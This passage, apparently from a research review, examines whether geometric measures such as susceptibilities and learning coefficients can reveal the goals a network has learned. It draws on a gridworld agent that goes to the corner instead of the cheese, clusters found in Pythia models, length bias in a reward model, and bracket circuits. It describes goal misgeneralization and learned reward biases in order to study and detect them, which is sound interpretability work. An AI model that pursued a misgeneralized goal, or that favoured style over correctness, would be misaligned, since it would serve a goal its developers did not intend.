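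To see whether distinguished directions correspond to anything in the computation, the team used activation steering, as Mini and colleagues had on the maze network. They recorded a layer's output with the cheese in its real place, then again with the cheese mirrored to the other side of the mouse. They multiplied the difference by a scale s, added it to the original output, and looked for the smallest s that changed the network's preferred move. At s = 1 the result equals the layer's output with the cheese mirrored, so the smallest s is the fraction of the swap needed to change the move. They reasoned that a more specialized algorithm should require a larger s.

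Distinguished directions did resist more. In uniformly trained agents, the average gap in s at the second fully connected layer was 0.076, and the gap had the predicted sign in 76% of the 79 usable runs. It was about as large in the two preceding layers, absent in the second convolutional block, and slightly reversed in the first convolutional block. The effect was much more consistent in agents for which the extra 20% of episodes had made "right" the only distinguished direction. Their mean gap was 2.27 times its standard deviation across runs, compared with 0.57 for uniformly trained agents with a single distinguished direction.

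So the clusters are related to something the network does, but it is less certain that this is a separate algorithm. A network that scores its best move far above the others will also be harder to steer, and extra practice from one direction could widen that margin without creating a new subroutine.

The team also averaged regret over weights sampled near the trained solution, separately for each of the four straight directions. Early in phase 3, the ranking of the directions by this average closely matched their ranking by susceptibility, with a mean correlation of 0.87 in the main runs. But both quantities come from the same posterior, so this mostly confirms that the asymmetry is a stable feature of the geometry. Steering is better evidence because it does not use the posterior.

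### Where the evidence disagrees

By the end of training, only 2 of 97 uniformly trained agents still had a distinguished direction under the original criterion. But the directions that had been distinguished early on were still harder to steer, and the gap had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. This is evidence against the clusters marking two subroutines that training slowly merged, because resistance to steering should then have evened out as the clusters faded. Susceptibilities from early in phase 3 also predicted the final steering results better than susceptibilities from the end of training did.

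The inheritance explanation is also open to question. When the cheese is in the corner in half of the episodes and later rewards are discounted slightly differently, some agents go directly from the blind policy to seeking the cheese. Of 104 agents trained this way, 79 had sought the corner first and 25 had not. At the end of training, the easy states stood out more clearly in the former corner-seekers, but those agents had also reached phase 3 later, so their clusters had had less time to fade. When the team compared agents 6,000 training steps after each had entered phase 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15). A weak correlation with time spent in phase 2 remained, but Elliott and colleagues conclude that they cannot detect a separate lasting effect of the corner-seeking phase.

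The steering results pointed away from an inherited subroutine, which should make "right" and "down" especially hard to steer in former corner-seekers. By the end of training, the gap between these directions and the other two was larger in agents that had skipped the corner-seeking phase (0.297) than in former corner-seekers (0.176).

A simpler explanation for much of this is how often the mouse encounters each kind of state. The easy states are 29% of all placements, but they make up about 58% of training episodes when the cheese is in the corner 40% of the time. The biased runs show that frequency alone can make a direction distinguished, even without an earlier corner-seeking phase from which to inherit it. Frequency would also explain why agents that skipped the phase still show the steering gap, though not why their gap is larger. In agents trained with the corner bias, the cluster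 of easy states does not appear consistently when the team measures susceptibilities with uniform starting states, so the cluster depends partly on the distribution used to measure it.

The susceptibilities also add only a little to what frequency predicts. In 64 of these agents, the direction alone ("right" or "down") explained 25% of the variance in steering resistance at the start of phase 3. Adding the more useful of two susceptibility measures raised this to 28%. At the end of training, the figures were 42% and 44%.

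The team also tried to use the susceptibilities in reverse, choosing starting states that should change how phase 3 develops. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) introduced this method. The team's attempt was informal and gave no clear result, but the method can work. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used it to reduce a preference for long answers in a much larger model.

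### Goals or routing

The clusters seem to reflect how the network handles different situations rather than what its goal is. The best evidence for this is the uniformly trained agents. They all seek the cheese once they reach phase 3, but one has "left" as its distinguished direction and another has "up", depending on the initial weights. We might guess from their susceptibilities alone that they had different goals.

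The same three groups of states dominate the susceptibilities in phases 1 and 2, even though the mouse behaves differently. In phase 1 it wanders up and left without using the image, and in phase 2 it heads for the corner while taking account of the cheese. The layers that respond change between the phases, which shows that the network has begun to use the image, but not what it uses the image for.

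A more basic reason to expect this is that the reward is always for reaching the cheese, so a mouse that takes shortest paths to the cheese is optimal from every starting state. Shifting the starting states changes how often each situation comes up, but cheese-seeking remains optimal. A shift can reveal that a mouse is seeking the corner instead, because from some starting states the cheese is not on its way to the corner. But the susceptibilities for these states stay close to zero in phase 2. The mouse earns nothing there, and small changes to its weights presumably don't help it enough to register.

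The split could still help researchers find goals. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied pursued the cheese in some situations and the corner in others. If susceptibilities revealed such a division in a network whose goals nobody knew, researchers would know which situations to compare and which layers to examine. They would then have to find out whether the network pursues different goals in those situations or the same goal in different ways.

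### Shifting the reward instead

Elliott and colleagues define another kind of susceptibility that they do not study, in which the reward changes and the starting states stay the same. They point out that expected reward splits into three parts:

R = Λᵀ M r

Here Λ lists how often each starting state occurs, and r lists the reward in each state. M depends on the policy and records how much time the mouse spends in each state from each starting state, with later visits counting for less. Shifting r changes which states are worth reaching, so it bears more directly on the mouse's goal than shifting Λ, which only changes where the mouse starts.

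Suppose we add a small bonus to the reward, and let B(w) be the expected bonus that the policy with weights w collects. Regret falls by B(w), apart from a constant, so the covariance formula becomes

χ = Cov(φ, B)

for an observable φ. This is closer to Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent. In their earlier study of the same agent the team had already suggested varying the reward, but no one has published the experiment.

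Comparing a bonus for steps toward the cheese with a bonus for steps toward the corner would not work well if the two were in opposite directions. If the mouse can only go one way or the other, whatever raises one bonus lowers the other by the same amount, so the two susceptibilities are equal in size and opposite in sign in every agent. Both are also close to zero in an agent that almost always goes the same way, whichever goal it has.

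A better experiment would test whether a change of destination carries over from one set of situations to another. It might go like this:

1. Take some agents trained with the cheese always in the corner and others trained with it anywhere. Sample weights near each solution, using episodes that pay as usual when the cheese is in the corner and pay nothing when it is elsewhere. Both kinds of agent then start with almost no regret.
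2. Add a small bonus for reaching a particular square, but only in episodes with the cheese on the left half of the board. In one version the bonus square is fixed on the board. In the other it is always two squares from the cheese, in the same direction.
3. As the observable, take how much more highly the network scores moves toward the bonus square than moves away from it when the cheese is on the right half. Use starting positions on all sides of the square, so that a general leaning toward one move cancels out.
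4. Repeat the measurement with only one component's weights varying at a time.

If the response carries over when the bonus square moves with the cheese, the network probably ties its destination to the cheese. If it carries over only when the square stays fixed, the destination is more likely a place on the board. If it carries over in neither case, the network may use separate routines for different situations, or a rule such as "always go up or left" with no stored destination. Starting-state susceptibilities cannot distinguish these cases.

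Elliott and colleagues warn that a change in reward can move the best policy away from the trained weights, and the susceptibility then can't be interpreted simply as a change in complexity. An observable based on the scores for moves does not depend on that interpretation. The experiment would also take fairly little compute on this board, because the same sampled weights can be used for every bonus and B(w) can be calculated exactly. The main risk is that a very confident network would barely respond to any small bonus, so a null result would be weak evidence. Retraining a few agents with the bonus would test the predictions. Overwriting activations in the most responsive layer, as Mini and colleagues did with their cheese channels, would test whether that layer stores the destination.

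## Structures found in language models

Elliott and colleagues knew in advance that their mouse could learn to seek either the corner or the cheese. Nobody has a similar list of possible goals for a language model, but researchers have used the same tools on language models and found a lot of structure. For each finding, we can ask whether it shows only that a structure is present or also that the structure is goal-like, and if so, what the goal is.

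### Stages of training and roles of attention heads

Much of this work concerns the small two-layer transformer with five known stages of training. It has 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer, and it was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated its learning coefficient throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where the curve leveled off. They then used other tests to find out what the network had learned in each stage. It had learned common pairs of tokens by about step 900 and then learned longer phrases, called multigrams. Its induction heads had formed by about step 17,500.

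A fifth stage takes up the remaining 65% of training. Hoogland and colleagues used the learning coefficient to locate its boundary, but they did not determine its main change using the tests they had applied to the earlier stages. If a goal formed during a stage like this, developers watching the coefficient would know that something had changed but not what.

In 2024, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked refined learning coefficients for each of this network's 16 heads. Heads with the same role had similar curves over training, so the curves separated the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads from the heads that handle multigrams. The study also found a previously unidentified group of heads that work together on multigrams. This is good evidence of structure and a division of labor. But the names of the roles came from examining what the heads attend to, and none of the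 roles is goal-like. An induction head, for example, does not compare possible continuations by their consequences.

### From response patterns to a body plan

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to look for groups of heads without defining the groups beforehand. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and computed every head's susceptibility to every token. They then ran a principal component analysis on each layer to find the few patterns of response that account for most of the variation.

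One pattern explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. In this pattern all the heads respond in the same direction, so it mostly sorts tokens by whether the network as a whole helps or hinders their prediction. The differences between heads are in the small remainder, which was still enough to distinguish the induction heads in four copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the change in loss when a head was removed, so they contain information that these simpler measures don't.

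Some heads seem to work against a pattern that others support. When a phrase such as "Prior Art" recurs in a patent, the susceptibilities of some heads become positive, which Baker and colleagues interpret as those heads suppressing the repetition. The measurement shows only that the heads push the same prediction in different directions, not that they have opposing aims.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these responses through training. They gave each token in its context a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the vectors with UMAP, which tries to place similar vectors close together. They colored the points by eight kinds of pattern, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, delimiters such as brackets, and repeated sequences.

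At step 900 the colors were mostly mixed. Between steps 900 and 9,000 they separated quickly, and the repeated sequences moved away from the rest as the induction heads formed. By the end of training the map was a long, thin body with colored stripes. The other three copies of the network developed a very similar arrangement.

The map also had an unexpected "spacing fin" made up of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a previously unknown mechanism for counting spaces. This is the best example so far of researchers using susceptibilities to find a structure they were not looking for. The fin's size is partly due to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which often leaves spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can also distort distances, so the team relied on large features of the map that they could check against the original vectors.

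### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In the largest survey, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections, including computer code, court opinions, scientific papers, patents, mathematics problems and emails from the energy company Enron. For each of the 780,000 examples, they computed a vector of 32 susceptibilities, one per component.

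To find clusters, they linked each example to its 45 nearest neighbors. They then simulated a walk along these links that started at a random example and kept returning to it, and looked for a set of examples with many links to each other and few to the rest. They removed each cluster they found and started again from another example. This produced 510 clusters, averaging 976 examples each, that together cover about 64% of the data.

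The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also checked 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. More than 90% of the examples fit the label in seven of these clusters, and fewer than 75% fit in only one.

The clusters follow what a token does more closely than how it looks. An asterisk used for multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. An opening parenthesis in "f(x)" is separate from one that labels a multiple-choice answer. Different tokens can also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w do when they name variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters contain:

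- sentence openings such as "However" and "Therefore"
- contractions, prepositions, and verbs such as "will" and "must"
- exponents in polynomials and dollar signs that begin or end a formula
- indentation in code and the closing tags of web pages
- fixed phrases such as "United States"
- commas between the addresses in Enron emails.

Two comparisons suggest that these clusters are more than a product of the method. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the posterior with random noise around the trained weights, they found only 288 clusters, and opening quotation marks no longer separated from closing ones. The clusters therefore depend partly on the shape of the loss landscape. They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, matched a feature found in the larger Pythia-70M.

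The team repeated the analysis on five larger models. They found 249 clusters in the largest, Pythia-1.4B, and most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in the smallest, Pythia-14M. The clusters from Pythia-14M also stayed fairly well separated when the team measured them with the larger models' susceptibilities. The lower count in Pythia-1.4B doesn't show that it has half as much structure as Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that clusters are harder to find in a larger model because sampling is harder, distances between longer vectors are noisier, and a model that responds to more patterns may have less distinct clusters. The team used up to 40 GPUs at once, for as long as five days per model.

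None of the labels describes a goal. The closest ones describe words used to express purpose or belief, such as "for" after a description of what something is used for, "order" in "in order", and "that" after verbs such as "believe". These clusters show that the network responds to how people write about purposes, but a network can predict "order" in "in order to win" without having winning as a goal.

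### Why none of the clusters looks like a goal

One explanation is that there was no goal to find. The Pythia models were trained only to predict text and were never rewarded for their effects on the world. Predicting human writing may require tracking the goals of the people it describes, but those are not the model's own goals. Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, might not do much of such tracking.

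Another explanation is that the data shifts could not have revealed a goal. Each shift makes one token slightly more common after one passage of ordinary text. The theory that Gordon and colleagues offer for the clusters makes the limitation clearer. They break the data down into patterns, called modes, that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation. Apart from a constant, the susceptibility vector for a token y after a context x is then

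χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ

Here α is a pattern in contexts and β is a pattern in continuations. The number s_αβ depends only on the text and measures how strongly the pair accounts for y following x. The vector χ_αβ is the network's response to the pair. Examples form a cluster when they share a strong pattern and the network responds strongly to it.

The toy example has three kinds of context, all ending in a period. A capitalized word always follows the first kind and a new line always follows the second, while either can follow the third. The analysis yields two modes, an average of the continuations and a contrast between a capitalized word and a new line. The third kind of context has no weight in the contrast. If both continuations were equally likely after every context, the contrast would disappear from the data.

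The same problem can arise with goals, as it did when the cheese was always in the corner. Suppose we want to know whether a chatbot aims to please its users or to inform them. If the accurate answer in our text is always the pleasing one too, no cluster can form around the difference between the two aims.

The clustering method could also miss a goal that affects nearly everything the network does. Before clustering, the team subtracted each vector's average over the components, which removes any response that all the components share. The method also discards the dense middle of the data, where examples are too similar to separate. It is therefore good at finding specialized responses, but a goal that influenced most predictions might not produce one.

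Both explanations are probably partly right. Given how it was trained, Pythia-14M very plausibly has no goals of its own. The absence of a goal-like cluster is not a good reason to think so, because the gridworld mouse did learn to seek cheese, and its susceptibilities still grouped situations mainly by how the network handled them. One could test the method by training a small language model with rewards for a known outcome, then repeating the survey on conversations where pursuing that outcome changes what the model writes. If no cluster reflected the outcome, the method would be at fault.

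### Length bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Reward models are a better place to look for something goal-like. Developers train them on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and then use their scores to train chatbots. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. A reward model has therefore learned preferences, although it only scores answers and takes no actions to bring about the ones it rates highly.

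In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They tested it on RM-Bench, which contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate. The model had learned to favor elaborate answers, since it chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

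The team used susceptibilities to find which training pairs were responsible for the bias. For each of 74,508 pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the posterior average of the loss on each of the three kinds of comparison. They then used these estimates to calculate a new weight for every pair, aiming to raise the loss on Easy comparisons, where the bias helps, and lower it on Hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they trained the model again on the reweighted data.

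| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Harmless questions that sound alarming (Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% |
| Reweighted with three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| Same, with refusal pairs restored | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 83.0% |
| Reweighted with fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% |

Reweighting with three losses raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 14.2 points and barely changed the overall average. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. The gain did not come simply from penalizing length. The new weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length between the two answers (−0.23). Weights based on length alone made the model overcorrect, so that it did better on Hard comparisons (72.0%) than on Easy ones (46.3%), and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points.

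The most informative result was a side effect, shown in the last column of the table. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version of the benchmark's questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Refusing to answer these questions counts as an error.

Wang and colleagues suspected that accuracy had fallen because of the low weights on 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The average weight of these pairs had dropped to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy recovered to 83.0%. So the same pairs can train a model both to answer harmless questions and to favor long answers, and a crude attempt to remove the preference for length also weakens what the model learned about answering harmless questions. Finer targets,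 with separate losses for five subject areas, avoided most of this damage but reduced the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

This is the closest these instruments have come to a learned preference in a large model, and it shows in detail where the preference came from. But RM-Bench, not the susceptibilities, had already identified the preference by testing behavior when style and correctness conflict, and the team built its targets from the same benchmark.

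The study also did not look for the preference inside the network. Elliott and Murfet distinguish two kinds of susceptibilities. One kind tracks losses on examples and describes how training data influence predictions. The other tracks components and relates patterns in the data to parts of the network. Wang and colleagues used only the first kind. Their matrix connects training pairs to benchmark results, so it can't show which attention heads detect length or whether the network represents length separately from quality.

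Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised Hard accuracy in other networks, by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. The team takes this as a sign that the weights describe something about the data and not only the model they came from. Being able to reuse the weights makes the method more practical, since the original calculation took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but it also makes them less useful as evidence about the internals of any one network.

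For comparison, the team cites SteerRM, a method that finds formatting features in a reward model's activations and suppresses them while the model runs. It requires no retraining, and its best reported gain on Hard comparisons, in a different reward model, was 13.2 points. Susceptibilities could help with this kind of intervention. Researchers could compute them for each attention head, using pairs in which the longer answer is worse, then edit the heads that responded most and check whether the model still favored longer answers.

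## Tests of whether geometry identifies an algorithm

Researchers can test whether the geometry identifies an algorithm by studying networks whose algorithms they already know and checking how much of each algorithm they can recover from the measurements. A goal or a search process is a particular kind of algorithm, so if the measurements can't be used to identify a rule for matching brackets, they are unlikely to be enough to identify a goal.

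Recognizing an algorithm can mean any of three tasks, which differ in difficulty. Discriminating means deciding which of two known algorithms a network runs. Locating means finding the components that carry out a computation. Interpreting means working out what an unknown component computes, without a list of candidates. A method would have to interpret to find a goal that nobody suspected.

### Susceptibilities in reverse

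Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse: researchers choose how they want the observables to respond and calculate which change in the training data should produce that response. Let dh list small changes in the weights of the training examples, and let dμ list the resulting changes in the posterior averages of the observables. Apart from a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each observable and a column for each example. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different choices of dh would produce the same response. The method in *Patterning* takes the smallest one,

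dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. If the data hardly affect some combination of observables, the formula calls for large changes to move it, and errors in χ grow accordingly. Wang and colleagues caution that a good estimate of χ can still give a poor estimate of χ⁺.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the small two-layer transformer, where earlier work had linked one pattern of susceptibilities to the induction heads. They retrained the network with different weights on the tokens that scored high on this pattern. Induction heads almost completely failed to form when the weight was zero. With a weight of four, they formed earlier, and the network often had three instead of the usual one or two. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network once.

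### Two rules for parentheses

Their other experiment is closer to the problem of the mouse and the cheese. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in (()()). The string ))(( has equal numbers of each kind but is not correctly nested. The training data leave out all strings like this one, so they fit two rules perfectly: the Nested rule, which checks the order of the parentheses, and the Equal-Count rule, which only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, as moving the cheese does for the mouse. A Nested network rejects these strings and scores close to 1, while an Equal-Count network accepts them and scores close to 0.

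Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule training produces. Both rules have zero loss, so the free energy formula favors the one with the lower learning coefficient. They therefore looked for training strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Each string x has two susceptibilities, one measured around Nested networks and one around Equal-Count networks. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size, the best way to favor Nested is to change each string's weight in proportion to

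χ_x(Equal-Count) − χ_x(Nested)

In an invented example, a string with values of 0.7 and 0.2 would gain weight, one with 0.2 and 0.7 would lose weight, and one with 0.6 and 0.6 would keep the same weight.

They measured 1,024 strings, using the three networks that scored highest on the omitted strings and the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of string stood out, "almost nested" and "almost equal". If each opening parenthesis is a step up and each closing one is a step down, a correctly nested string ends at zero and never goes below it. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They were hard for Nested, so more of them should raise its λ. "Almost equal" strings, which were supposed to be hard for Equal-Count, end two steps above or below zero and spend at least as long below zero as above it.

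Wang and Murfet then generated thousands of new strings of each type, added them to the training data in place of other incorrect strings, and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training data | Measured change in λ | Mean score on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

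With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost equal strings, Nested became more common, but because the new data made Nested simpler, not because it made Equal-Count more complex, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal changes. The reward model experiment departed even further from that assumption. Wang and colleagues calculate that the changes they asked for were about as large as the losses themselves, so the formula could be expected to give only a direction.

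In the parentheses experiment, both rules give the same answer on every string used to steer the training. Neither the Nested networks nor the Equal-Count networks make mistakes to begin with, but small changes to their weights cause different mistakes in each. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because it shows that the geometry can contain information about how a network will generalize that is missing from its answers on the training data. In the two-weight example with the cheese and the clock, by contrast, situations that didn't separate the two goals gave the same susceptibility for both mice.

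It is less clear how much the susceptibilities added to common sense. Both types of string have totals that differ by two. In almost nested strings, the running count falls below zero only at the very end, so checking for dips helps little and counting is safer. In almost equal strings, the count stays below zero for a long time, so checking for dips easily rejects them. Someone who thought about the two rules might have chosen the same strings. Wang and Murfet compared their datasets only with the original data, not with hand-picked strings.

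The results also support the direction of the theory's prediction more than its size. If the original score of 0.310 means that about three networks in ten learned Nested, then with 200,000 training strings, the odds formula n^Δλ implies that λ is only about 0.07 higher for Nested than for Equal-Count. A gap of 1 would make Nested about 200,000 times less likely than Equal-Count. Either the two rules are almost equally complex, or the frequencies depend on factors the formula omits, such as the starting weights and the training path.

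This experiment distinguishes between two algorithms that the researchers knew before they measured anything. They used the networks' scores on the omitted strings to decide which networks counted as examples of each. A stricter test would hide those scores, group the networks by their susceptibilities alone, and check whether the groups matched the algorithms.

Wang and Murfet propose using the same method against goal misgeneralization by choosing data that make "go to the corner" more complex than "go to the cheese". The informal attempt to steer the gridworld mouse failed, and even a successful attempt would first have needed a corner-seeking agent and a cheese-seeking agent to measure. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their proposals assume we can specify which structures are undesirable. One example is requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data, which assumes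 somebody can already identify those patterns.

### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

The parentheses networks learned only parentheses. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model that had learned bracket matching from ordinary text and code. The model has a billion parameters and 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 copies saved during training.

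The task uses up to four kinds of bracket. After "( [ {", the next closing bracket has to be "}". The standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open, and closes the most recent one. By the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which are usually valid too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

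Ji and colleagues identified the circuit with probes and interventions, without using geometry. It has 26 components in five stages, which

1. encode the current token
2. update the stack
3. read which type of bracket has to close next
4. turn that type into a closing bracket
5. shape the final prediction.

To check the second stage, they removed the 24-dimensional part of the activations that represents the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This gave them an account of a mechanism that did not depend on the geometry and could be compared with it. Studies of large language models had lacked such an account.

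### Curvature and causal effect

Their main geometric measure is the Fisher information, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change when its weights move. If a component's weights move by a small amount u, the difference between the old and new predictions is about

½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The trace of F adds up the curvature in all directions, so it is large when small changes to the component have large effects.

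The learning coefficient λ reflects how many constraints the loss places on a component, and Ji and colleagues use a simple example to show that this number does not determine how much the component matters. Their model has one weight θ, trained to the value 1, and a loss of ½s²(θ − 1)². The loss fully determines the weight, so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. But setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.5 when s = 1 and 50 when s = 10.

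They measured all 144 components in all 154 saved copies. To measure a component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They then tested whether geometry and causal effect rise and fall together from one saved copy to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The result is a rank correlation, where 1 means the two sets of changes have the same order and 0 means no relationship.

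The median correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Replacing each component's causal effect with the median across the whole model gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that the components share. Part of it is specific to each component, since pairing a trace with the causal effect of another randomly chosen component gave only 0.26.

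| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the model-wide trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Fisher information for scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The last measure looks excellent, but it is nearly an intervention itself. It records how sharply the predictions respond when the component's output grows or shrinks slightly, and the causal test shrinks the same output to zero. Once the team accounted for this measure, the Fisher trace was almost unrelated to causal effect (0.07). Researchers can use the measure to find which components matter with little computation, but they have to disturb the components one at a time.

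The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three to a learning coefficient. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × cμ / (1 + cμ)

where c sets how much curvature a direction needs in order to count. The team used c = 1,000,000. A direction with a curvature of 0.0001 then contributes 0.495. If its curvature grows a hundredfold, it contributes 0.49995. The Fisher trace would register that growth, but the count barely moves.

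This seems to be what happened in the circuit. The count followed changes in causal effect for components outside it (0.47) but hardly at all for components inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues conclude that circuit components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to watch a goal develop, because a learning coefficient might detect when a mechanism first appears but miss its growth into something that controls behavior.

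The count also kept growing, by about a factor of four for each tenfold increase in c, because the curvatures range smoothly from large to tiny with no gap between the directions that matter and those that don't. The number of constrained directions in this model is therefore defined only relative to a chosen scale.

A change in a component's geometry may not show what that component has learned, because changes elsewhere in the network also affect it. The team combined weights from copies of the model saved earlier and later in training to find out where changes in the Fisher trace came from. A component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, weights in later parts of the network for 44%, and weights in earlier parts for 35%. The trace rose late in training mainly because the components were receiving different inputs.

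### Natural text, redundancy and sampling

At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect. At the settings used, the estimate gave almost no information beyond curvature, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking by Fisher trace, a measure of curvature.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues measured both the geometry and the causal effects again on this text, so the fall can't be due to the circuit having been identified on different text. Noise may be part of the reason, because they scored only 177 natural positions, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones. The result also depends on the units for the weights. When the team moved all weights by the same absolute amount instead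 of in proportion to their typical size, the correlation was 0.86 on synthetic text and 0.56 on natural text. It still fell, but from a much higher level, and no theory establishes which units are right.

Components that can stand in for each other cause a different problem. Partway through training, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer at once reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their separate effects, but not their joint effect (0.03). If several components each stored a copy of a goal, a survey of single components could miss all of them. Measurements on pairs of components did correlate with how the pairs interact, at about 0.15.

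The usual sampling method also worked badly here. Under the standard settings of a widely used software package, every sampling run ended outside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The runs typically moved the weights by at least three times the weights' normal size. Most of the resulting estimates of λ were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. Ji and colleagues avoided this by calculating curvature directly and by rejecting samples that changed the predictions too much. They tested one model on one task, so the failure may not carry over to other studies. Still, it is a reason to check how far sampling moves the weights before trusting an estimate from a large model.

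### From locating to interpreting

Elliott and Murfet simulated a second grid of magnets, with three regions and two probe magnets in each. Locating worked well here. Every probe had its largest covariance with its own region, from about 25 to 41, and the covariances between the two regions separated by a wall were close to zero. The regions have no functions, so there was nothing further to interpret.

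In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace is unreliable even for locating individual heads. At the end of training, four of the five heads that read the required bracket type from the stack had traces between 0.047 and 0.052, while two heads that the team had picked at random from outside the circuit had higher traces, 0.058 and 0.065.

We could know that a head matters without knowing what it does. Ji and colleagues could say that certain heads read the stack because the bracket algorithm defines the stack's exact value at every position. They could therefore look for those values in the activations, remove them, and check whether the model failed as expected. They say that geometric measurements alone are not enough to determine which computation has changed.

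Susceptibilities are easier to interpret because each one corresponds to a particular piece of data that people can read. If one group of networks were especially sensitive to strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end, a researcher might guess that those networks check nesting, but would still have to test the guess on new strings.

### Replacing brackets with goals

To repeat these experiments with goals, experimenters would need agents whose goals they had established in some other way. They could train many mice with the cheese mostly in the corner, then move the cheese to see what each mouse seeks, just as the omitted strings were used to sort the parentheses networks. They would also need interventions like those on the maze network's cheese channels, because a mouse can reach the cheese without storing the cheese's position as a destination.

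The test should include pairs of agents that pursue the same goal with different algorithms, such as a look-up table and a search, and pairs that use the same algorithm for different goals, such as the cheese and the clock. A measurement that responds only to the algorithm would distinguish the agents in the first kind of pair but not in the second. Without both kinds, researchers could easily mistake a detector of algorithms for a detector of goals. This is a realistic risk, because the gridworld mice that all sought cheese still differed in their susceptibilities.

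The people measuring the geometry should not know which agent is which, and they should use only situations like those in training, where the goals don't conflict. They should also try simpler predictors, such as the Fisher information and how confidently the agent chooses each move. If those did equally well, the more compute-intensive measurements would have added nothing. Repeating the test on different boards would show whether the result holds in other settings. The agreement in Pythia-1B mostly did not hold when the setting changed.

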